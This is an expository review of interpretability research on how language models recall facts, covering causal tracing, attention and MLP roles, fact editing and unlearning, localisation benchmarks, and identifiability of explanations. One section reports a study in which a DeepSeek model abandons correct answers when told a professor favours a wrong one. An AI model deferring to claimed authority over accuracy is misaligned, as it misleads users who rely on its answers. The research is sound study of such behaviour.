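Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined the extraction step more closely in Pythia-2.8B, using a small handwritten set of facts. One prompt was "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each attention head adds directly to the logit of "Italy", and divided that amount according to which tokens the head had read from. Four kinds of component contributed at the last token:

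- Subject heads read the name and extract facts about it, whatever the prompt asks. One of them boosts "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country.
- Relation heads read the question and boost many answers of the right type, such as countries, regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers also boost many answers of the right type.

A head counted as a subject head if, averaged over prompts with the same relation, it drew more than ten times as much from the subject's tokens as from the relation's, and as a relation head if the reverse was true. No single contribution has to identify the answer by itself. The model picks "Italy" because it is both a fact about the Colosseum and the name of a country, so it gets support from both the subject and the relation.

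Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 12 but −0.5 for 8 or 9, so its sign gives the right answer even though neither part tests for divisibility by 6.

If recall works like this, causal tracing detects only part of it. Causal tracing corrupts only the subject, so a relation head boosts countries just as much in the corrupted run as in the clean one, and restoring its output changes almost nothing. Chughtai and colleagues similarly found that patching the leading relation heads did not reduce performance on average. Measuring the logit difference between two countries also misses these heads, even though they help explain why the model answers "Italy" and not "Rome" or "gladiators".

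The same picture could explain the reversal curse. Lookup starts from the subject's name, so training on "A is B" strengthens recall of B from A without creating a way to recall A from B. Chughtai and colleagues describe their evidence for this as indirect.

### How a name becomes a sport

Neither study explains how the MLP layers do the lookup. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to work this out for one narrow kind of fact, which sport an athlete plays, in *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind. They studied Pythia 2.8B's recall of this fact for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, and began each prompt with the example of Tiger Woods playing golf.

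They reduced the model's computation to three parts. Attention in the first two layers combines the name's tokens at the last token of the name. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a representation from which a linear classifier can read the sport. Later attention heads, especially head 20 in layer 16, extract the sport and pass it to the end of the prompt.

To test this, Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the model with simpler substitutes and checked how often it still got the sport right:

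| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full model | 100% |
| Everything from layer 16 on replaced by a linear classifier built from that head's weights | 98% |
| Attention outputs from layer 2 on also replaced by their averages, with more MLP layers kept | Up to 94% |
| The same, stopping after MLP layer 6 | 85% |

The lookup hardly depends on the golf example. When the model read only an athlete's name, the classifier identified the sport only slightly less accurately.

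MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 had large effects on the answer, even though the sport was mostly readable by layer 6. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these later layers amplify a fact already looked up. A method like tracing, which scores layers by their effect on the answer, would rate these layers highly without distinguishing amplification from lookup.

They had much less success inside the five lookup layers. Looking up a name requires something like a logical AND, because "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" should both lead to basketball without "Michael Duncan" doing so. The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons each recognise certain combinations of first name and surname, then directly add everything the model knows about those people. Several results contradict it:

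- Cutting the connections between the MLP layers, especially those from layer 2, damaged the lookup. If each neuron worked directly from the name, the layers would not need one another's outputs.
- Nanda and colleagues took nine facts about Michael Jordan and removed neurons one at a time. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another.
- Most of the AND effect reaching the main extraction head did not come from neurons that computed the AND themselves.

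For the last result, they compared a neuron's average activity across four groups of names:

excess = both names match − only the first name matches − only the surname matches + neither matches

A neuron that is active only for "Michael Jordan" scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A neuron that adds up evidence from the two names scores 0, and one that responds to either name scores −1. This score has the same form as the interaction between two components in a causal trace. By this measure, neurons that newly computed an AND and fed it directly to the extraction head accounted for a median of about 23% of the total effect, so earlier layers had apparently done much of the computation.

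The second hypothesis is that early layers scramble the combined name so that people who share a first name no longer have similar representations, and later layers match the scrambled version to a sport. The strict form predicts that a probe will do no better than chance until the matching begins, then improve suddenly. But a probe was already right about 50% of the time at the start, where chance is 33%, and improved fairly smoothly, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. A looser version, in which the early layers also carry some information about the sport, fits the evidence, but the team found it extremely hard to test.

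They did find one neuron in layer 5 that tended to be more active for baseball players, and removing it raised the model's loss on those players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links" headings. The Google DeepMind team said it had "mostly failed" to reverse-engineer the lookup.

All nine facts about Michael Jordan are available at the same token, but different neurons seem to supply them. The facts may therefore have separate causes, even though they share a state that represents him. This result covers only one athlete, however, and self-repair could have hidden the effects of removing single neurons.

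Later work gives some reason to think neurons could still explain more. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the learned features many researchers now use instead. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for MLP weights that store a chosen set of facts without any training, at the best rate information theory allows. The construction also works for factual recall inside a transformer block. This shows how an MLP layer could do the lookup, but a trained model may do it differently.

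### Editing the lookup layers

Researchers can identify the lookup layers without fully understanding them, and Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested whether this is enough to make better edits. They reasoned that methods such as causal tracing, which score components by their effect on the output, may favour the extraction step. Editing that step could stop the model from giving the fact in one format while leaving it available to heads that answer other kinds of question. Editing the lookup step should change what all these heads receive.

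Guo and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which components to train in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Two methods chose components by their effect on the output. These were causal tracing and attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching. The researchers also tested the lookup layers and a random selection, and gave all four selections the same number of trainable parameters. For comparison, they also trained all the MLP layers or the whole model. In each case, they fine-tuned the chosen weights to change certain facts while preserving other facts and ordinary text prediction.

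They chose the lookup layers by hand, using a different method for each dataset. For athletes' sports, they trained a probe at every layer and chose the MLP layers where probe accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models.

CounterFact has too many answers for such a probe, so they used path patching, which changes what one component sends to another without changing its other connections. They first found the attention heads and MLP layers with the largest direct effect on the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, and treated these as the extraction step. Then they looked for MLP layers that affected the answer through those components, and kept the ones that changed the logit difference by more than 0.02.

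This second method is closer to causal tracing than the contrast suggests, because it also measures effects on the output. It adds the requirement that the effect pass through the components that extract the answer.

In one test, Guo and colleagues trained the models to forget that basketball players play basketball. They then asked about the players in the original format and as a multiple-choice question with four sports. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, served as a check for side effects:

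| Weights trained | Basketball answers, original format | Basketball answers, multiple choice | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

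After training only the components that tracing chose, the models still picked basketball in most multiple-choice questions. Editing the lookup layers cut that share to nearly zero. But training the whole model cut it to 19.6%, so most of the improvement over tracing didn't require any localisation. Editing the lookup layers still did better than training the whole model, but by a much smaller margin, and it did slightly less damage to general knowledge.

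All the forgotten facts in this test have the same answer, so a model could do well by simply avoiding "basketball". The 11.0% is below the 25% that guessing would give. A stricter test assigned each of 16 or 64 athletes a random wrong sport. In multiple-choice questions, edits to the lookup layers produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits chosen in other ways.

On CounterFact, editing the lookup layers also worked best on multiple-choice questions, and usually on reworded prompts. But when Guo and colleagues made the edits in four successive batches, editing random components worked better on the reworded prompts.

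### Is the old fact still there?

Multiple-choice questions test only whether the model still uses a fact in that format. Guo and colleagues therefore retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes whose facts had been edited, then asked about the other half. If an edit had only hidden the facts, a little retraining might bring all of them back. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the facts in the other half after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

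Tracing was again an unusually weak comparison. Training the lookup layers still worked best, but training the whole model, all the MLP layers or random components gave competitive results. The test was also informative only for individual athletes, because every model relearned the whole set when all the changed athletes played one sport, and no model recovered more than 7% on CounterFact.

Guo and colleagues also trained probes on athletes whose facts they had not edited, then used the probes on athletes whose sports they had changed. After edits guided by output effects, the probes could still detect the original sport in early layers with almost 100% accuracy. After edits to the lookup layers, the probes detected the original sport least often and the new one earliest.

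Some of this difference comes from the location of the edits. An edit to later layers alone doesn't change the states before them, so a probe there will still find the old answer, however thorough the edit. Guo and colleagues also chose the lookup layers for sports because probe accuracy rose there, so testing with a probe somewhat favours that choice. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model or random MLP layers did about as well. The multiple-choice results are stronger evidence because they didn't influence the choice of layers.

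### Did tracing choose the wrong step?

Guo and colleagues explain tracing's poor results by its preference for extraction over lookup. To check, they calculated how much of each step's weights the two output-based methods had selected when editing 16 CounterFact facts:

| Method | Extraction heads selected | Extraction MLP layers selected | Lookup MLP layers selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 50.0% | 60.0% | 9.1% |
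| Causal tracing | 30.0% | 30.0% | 36.4% |

The explanation fits the attribution patching results well. But causal tracing selected a slightly larger share of the lookup layers than of the extraction components, so by this count it did not miss the lookup step.

In a further test, the researchers left the weights unchanged but trained a mask to switch off about 6 million of them. With the components that tracing had chosen, the mask switched off 0.15% of the weights in the extraction MLP layers, 0.13% in the lookup layers and 0.11% in the extraction heads. These shares are too similar to show a clear preference. The components that tracing selected also varied between models. On CounterFact, tracing favoured lookup layers only in Gemma-2-9B.

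Another possibility is that edits are fragile because training includes both the lookup and extraction steps. The easiest way for fine-tuning to change the answer in the training format could be to alter the extraction step, and it may do so even when it can also alter the lookup. Restricting training to the lookup layers prevents this. This explanation would account for why a selection with 36.4% of the lookup weights still gives fragile edits, but it is harder to reconcile with how well training the whole model worked.

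Guo and colleagues searched for good learning rates when training the lookup layers, the weights chosen by causal tracing, and the whole model, then reused those settings for the other selections. They report that the best rate depends strongly on which weights are trained, so attribution patching and random selection may have been at a disadvantage.

Even if editing the lookup layers clearly worked best, that would be only indirect evidence about what causes recall. These layers process the name early, so a change there reaches every later component that reads the name, whatever the question. An edit there would therefore carry over between formats whether the layers had stored the fact or were just a good place to override it. Guo and colleagues present their findings as qualifying Hase and colleagues' result that localisation doesn't help editing. The two are compatible, because a tracing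 score can be a poor guide to where to edit even if some other account of the mechanism is useful.

### Planting facts in known weights

Nobody knows for certain which weights hold the facts that a model learned in ordinary training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, got round this by deciding in advance where the facts would go. They used invented facts about fictitious authors and the output vectors of individual MLP neurons, the vectors v in the key–value account, in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. The experiment had three steps:

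1. They trained a model on the 90% of facts it was meant to keep, updating all its weights.
2. They picked 10% of the neurons' output vectors at random, from the whole network, and taught the model the remaining facts by changing only those vectors.
3. They made the model forget these facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

If it helps to know where a fact is stored, unlearning should work better when it changes those vectors than when it changes others. To compare the two, Lee and colleagues measured how much of an answer the model had to see before it could complete the rest correctly. They then blended the weights from before and after unlearning in small steps, plotted forgetting against retention, and used the area under the curve as a single score for both.

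The correct vectors had no reliable advantage over the random ones. With one standard unlearning method in Llama, the correct vectors scored 0.619 and the random ones 0.625. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, no difference was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3).

Lee and colleagues then tried a more direct target. They pushed each MLP layer's output towards that of the model that had never learned the facts, instead of training on the answers. Changing the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones. So even if we knew exactly which weights store a fact, they may not be the only ones, or the best ones, to change to remove it.

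This result doesn't necessarily contradict Guo and colleagues, who compared different stages of recall. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the correct and random vectors were both scattered over the network, so both sets probably included plenty from the early MLP layers. Random vectors may have worked well because some of them were in places where they could change the lookup. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about whether the stage matters, though it is strong evidence that an edit doesn't need the exact weights.

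It is also less relevant to how models store facts during ordinary training, where every weight can change. The main scores measure what the models still produce, so they don't show whether the old facts would return after retraining.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested that on a larger scale with planted facts. They taught OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters the email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Ordinary text could still change any weight. The models then had to forget three of the groups and remember the other three.

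Existing unlearning methods barely distinguished the weights in the target region from the rest. Boglioni and colleagues scored each method by the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the target region would rank above one from outside it, based mainly on how the method had changed each weight. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. OracleGrad, which was given the location of the target region, scored 0.915.

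They then retrained the models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times about each forgotten person. Models treated with OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but those treated with SimNPO, the best existing method, leaked just as few phone numbers and driver's licences. Using the correct location therefore did not consistently help.

We also can't attribute OracleGrad's advantage to location alone, because its training objective differs from SimNPO's. Lee and colleagues made a better comparison by keeping the objective the same and changing only which vectors training could update. Combining that comparison with the retraining test would show whether removing a fact from the wrong weights makes it easier to recover.

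The poor scores don't show whether causal tracing works, either. Boglioni and colleagues did not run tracing, although one of the methods, AlphaEdit, derives from ROME and uses layers chosen with tracing in mind. Tracing measures the effect of whole states or layers, so it could hardly pick out single weights scattered at random through the network.

Some evidence suggests that location matters for facts a model learned normally. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found vectors in two models' weights that correspond to particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. Directly damaging the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. The researchers found the vectors by reading the weights through the output matrix,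 without tracing any answers.

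## Can any such test single out one mechanism?

Some of causal tracing's faults come from its settings, such as the kind of noise and the choice of metric. Others may affect every method that changes part of a network and measures the effect on the answer. To find out, researchers have tested localisation methods on networks where they already know which parts produce the answer, and have studied networks small enough to check every possible explanation.

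### Finding information planted in known weights

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) planted sentences in language models and tested whether five methods could find the neurons that stored them. The 156 sentences defined things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of a model, picked 0.1% or 1% of its MLP neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model could reproduce the sentence. They then used each method to list the most important neurons in every layer, and scored it by the share of the trained neurons on the list.

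All five methods did far better than chance. The best, Hard Concrete, trains a mask that switches off as many neurons as possible while the model still produces the sentence. When 0.1% of a model's neurons had been trained, the 0.5% that Hard Concrete picked out included more than 80% of the trained neurons in three of the four models. A random selection of the same size would include about 0.5% of them.

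Localisation can therefore work when there is a small, definite location to find. The experiment ensured there was one by freezing every other weight, but ordinary training may not produce one. Chang and colleagues also point out that reproducing a sentence word for word differs from knowing a fact.

Their second benchmark used text that models had memorised in ordinary training, such as quotations and postal addresses. They switched off the 0.5% of neurons that each method ranked highest for one text, then measured how much accuracy the model lost on that text and on the other memorised texts. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

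| How the method ranks neurons | Accuracy lost on the chosen text (points) | Accuracy lost on other texts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained mask (Hard Concrete) | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Trained mask (Slimming) | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| Switching off one neuron at a time | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Size of activations | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| At random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Chang and colleagues did not test causal tracing. The closest method they tested switches off one neuron at a time, and it did worse than the trained masks at erasing the chosen text. They infer that the effects of single neurons don't reliably predict the effect of removing many together, and causal tracing has the same weakness.

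No method found neurons used for only one text. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the neurons that Hard Concrete selected lowered the model's score by 57.7 points on the chosen text, but also by 14.7 points on the others. In GPT-2 XL, the damage to other texts was often greatest for related ones. For example, erasing one address also damaged other addresses. The benchmark can't distinguish an imprecise method from a model that uses the same neurons for related texts.

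### Ranking the connections in a known circuit

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together perform a task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, included a network that they had trained to do the task with John and Mary through a circuit of their own choosing. Each method ranked the network's connections by importance. Its score was the probability that a connection from the circuit ranked above one from outside it, so guessing should score about 0.5:

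| How the method ranks connections | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradients averaged over several steps (the best version) | 0.81 |
| Trained mask | 0.74 |
| Similarity between vectors, with no intervention | 0.71 |
| At random | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 |

The gradient methods only estimate the effects that exact patching measures, yet they ranked the connections much better. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and it treats each connection separately. The second reason can't explain the gap by itself, because the gradient methods treat connections separately too. The random ranking's score of 0.44 also suggests that results from this one network are noisy.

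For models whose circuits nobody knows, the benchmark keeps the highest-ranked connections and gives all the others their values from a different prompt:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing kept))

Here m is a logit difference, and a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the whole model's logit difference. Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and averaged its distance from 1. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, exact patching did best, with a distance of 0.02. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, exact patching had a distance of 0.49, compared with 0.01 for the best gradient method and 0.72 for random circuits.

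Both benchmarks suggest that even accurate measurements of each part's effect can be a poor guide to which parts work together, so this problem isn't unique to causal tracing.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

More than one circuit may be faithful. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics for this problem. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given set of criteria. Checking this requires a network small enough to search exhaustively, so they trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

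They searched for explanations in two ways:

- Circuit first: they deleted everything outside a candidate circuit and checked whether the rest still computed XOR without errors. For each circuit that passed, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activity.
- Algorithm first: they started from a way of computing XOR, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both", and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To pass, a placement had to respond to every swap of these values exactly as the algorithm would.

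The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. The second search tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect placements, including some for each algorithm. The tests therefore did not determine what the network was computing or where.

Counting circuits probably overstates the number of real rival explanations, because the whole network counts as a perfect circuit and some circuits may contain others. The number of placements is harder to dismiss, because it excludes any placement that is only a narrower version of another.

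As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had just one circuit interpretation. A larger network that distinguished images of the digits 0 and 1 had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates did not reduce it significantly further. Language models also use the same weights for many tasks, so they may have fewer explanations for each task than their size suggests. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results might not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in those models should show why.

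A causal trace of one fact is a much weaker test of an explanation than these tests were. An explanation of the XOR network had to give the right output for every combination of inputs, whereas a trace measures only how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers on one prompt.

### Does the explanation have to be unique?

When either of two components is enough to produce the answer, the results of causal tests can be consistent with several explanations. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a network copies its input X to A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Circuits with only A, only B or both all give the right output. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, because the circuits with only A and only B are the same size.

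With a further intervention, only the circuit with both components passes every test. When X is 0, setting A to 1 makes the network output 1, but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that includes only A in the same way.

Adding interventions never increases the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between them.

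The paper applies this reasoning to methods like causal tracing. Once we fix the model, the prompts, the corruption and the state to restore, the indirect effect has a single correct value. But there may be no single correct account of where the mechanism resides, because other mechanisms could produce the answer equally well. More prompts and noise samples would improve the estimate of the effect but wouldn't resolve that ambiguity.

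Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it lets us predict and control the network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying entities but give the same predictions. If uniqueness does matter, preferring simple explanations may not provide it. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise successful explanation.

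*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view, but recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one. People who believe that a network implements one true algorithm have even more reason to care about identifiability, since they need evidence that rules out the other candidates.

One place where an intervention works is enough to change the model's answer in one kind of sentence, but not to delete a fact or to show that all expressions of that fact share one cause.

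### Convincing results from random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The equivalent experiment in interpretability is to analyse a network with random weights, which can't have learned anything.

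*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using BERT and 100 copies of it with random weights. At every layer, the probe on the trained model did much better than guessing, but the paper's statistical test did not distinguish it from the probes on the random copies. Random layers can preserve much of the information in a text's words, so a probe can read that information even if the network has computed nothing useful.

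The test can also come out in a trained network's favour. When the paper probed for parts of speech, the middle layers of trained BERT did significantly better than the random copies. The p-value is simple to calculate:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

Just 20 random networks can be enough to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

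Methods that intervene on a network can also fail to single out one mechanism. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods for matching a network to an algorithm can in general produce explanations even for random networks. Flexible ways of translating the network's states into the algorithm's values make this easier. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear translations substantially improved scores for finding a chosen concept in a competition based on MIB. Because such translations are flexible, the improvement may come from a better account of how models represent concepts, from the extra flexibility, or from both. Running the same search on random networks would help distinguish these possibilities.

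This baseline is awkward to apply to causal tracing because a random network doesn't answer "Seattle" in the first place, so damaging the name barely lowers that answer's probability and leaves nothing to restore. One could instead trace whatever token the random network ranks highest, randomise only a few layers, or use a checkpoint from early in training. If those traces also showed an early site, the site would be poor evidence of stored facts. Traces of grammar and ordinary text lack an early peak, which already suggests that transformers don't produce one automatically.

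### A signal that disappeared in new cases

Circuit-finding methods can give different answers when researchers change the data or the settings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes. If the estimates are noisy, more data will help. More data won't help if several explanations fit equally well, because small choices then determine which one a method returns. A method can also score well on average without giving stable answers. Methods that average gradients over several steps did best overall in MIB, but the earlier finding that the selected components change with the noise amplitude came from a method of this kind.

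Searching many places and reporting the best one creates a further problem. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, encountered it when they studied why a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gives in to authority. They asked it multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a note that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong option. On 48 questions, the model switched from the right answer to the professor's.

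They copied states from the run without the note into the run with it, and measured how much this restored the right answer's lead over the professor's answer. To find places that mattered specifically for switching to the professor's answer, they compared questions where the model had switched with similar ones where it had kept its answer. They scanned 144 places, covering six layers at each of the last 24 input tokens, using 33 questions of each kind. Copying the states at some places restored more of the lead on the questions where the model had switched.

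Other tests did not confirm that difference. When Li and colleagues patched the most promising places together, the model recovered less on those questions than on the comparison questions. It also recovered less when they chose places using one part of the data and tested them on another. Of seven patching tests, only the original scan gave a positive result.

The largest of 144 noisy differences will usually be positive even if none of the places matters, so the scan alone isn't enough to confirm its best result. Despite the failed tests, the model may still have a compact mechanism for deferring to authority. The negative differences are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues limited each recovery score to between 0 and 1, and because the size of the lead to be recovered varied between questions. The experiment also concerns a change of answer under pressure, which may work quite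 differently from recalling a fact.

In causal tracing, the average early site is fairly safe from this problem because it has reappeared in many models and sets of facts, but the peak for a single fact is much less safe. A ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL has 480 states, and the peak is the one with the highest score. One could check a peak by choosing it with some noise samples and wordings, then measuring the effect at that state with different ones. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they chose an expert using half of their facts and tested it on the rest.

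### Stronger tests for a fact

Each of these tests supports a different claim about the Space Needle:

| Test | Result needed | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention | Inserting the Colosseum's value changes the city to Rome but leaves the building's height and architect alone | This part of the state can control the city separately from other facts | Whether other parts can too |
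| Causal scrubbing | "Seattle" survives when everything outside the proposed mechanism gets values from other prompts | The proposed mechanism is sufficient | Whether another mechanism is also sufficient |
| Random components | The chosen components matter more than random sets of the same size and type | The effect depends on this location | Whether these components hold the fact or only pass it on |
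| Random networks | The same search finds much less in networks with random weights | The effect depends on what the model learned | Which part of that learning concerns this fact |
| Held-out prompts | A location chosen with some wordings also works for new ones | The result extends to prompts of the kind tested | Other question formats and languages |

An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test a prediction about how a network computes its output. Researchers write down an algorithm that the network might be using, swap the same intermediate value in the algorithm and the network, and check whether their outputs agree. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which they do. If they always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that responds to interventions as the network does.

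Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with 17 + 25. Someone adding by hand carries a 1 from the units column, because 7 + 5 is 12. In 30 + 47 there is nothing to carry, so using that sum's carry in the first sum should change the answer from 42 to 32. When they searched Gemma-2 2B for a part of the state that behaves like this, the results were no better than chance. Either the model doesn't carry a 1 in this way or the search couldn't find where it does. Because the prediction can fail, a success is more informative than a high restoration score.

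They ran the same kind of test on facts about cities. Suppose the prompt is "Paris is on the continent of", and we replace the part of the state thought to hold the country with its value from Tokyo. The model should still answer "Europe". If the prompt asks for the country, however, the answer should become "Japan". Half of the test prompts asked about the fact being swapped, so an intervention that always changed the answer, or never did, would be right about half the time. These are the average accuracies across layers in Gemma-2 2B:

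| Part of the state swapped | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for that fact | 75% | 57% | 62% |
| Selected dimensions | 66% | 53% | 54% |
| The whole state | 48% | 49% | 45% |

Even at the best layers, swapping whole states was only 56% to 62% accurate, little better than a coin toss. Causal tracing usually restores a whole state or a whole MLP output, so a high score can't show that the model represents a city's country separately from its continent or language.

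Trained directions did better, reaching 85% for continents at the best layer, though only 67% for countries. This is evidence that the model's representations of these facts are at least partly separate. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses those directions, because a trained direction can also work by combining a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a whole explanation at once. Suppose we think the model uses the state at "Needle" only to identify the building, and the states at later words only to identify the question. We could replace the state at "Needle" with one from a differently worded sentence about the Space Needle, and the later states with ones from the same question about another building. We would also replace everything the explanation treats as irrelevant with values from an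 unrelated prompt. If the explanation is right, the model should still answer "Seattle" about as often as before.

This test is more demanding than restoring one state, because it checks the claim that the rest of the network doesn't matter. But vague explanations pass it more easily than precise ones. An explanation that treats every detail of every state as relevant leaves nothing to replace, so it always passes without showing where the fact is.
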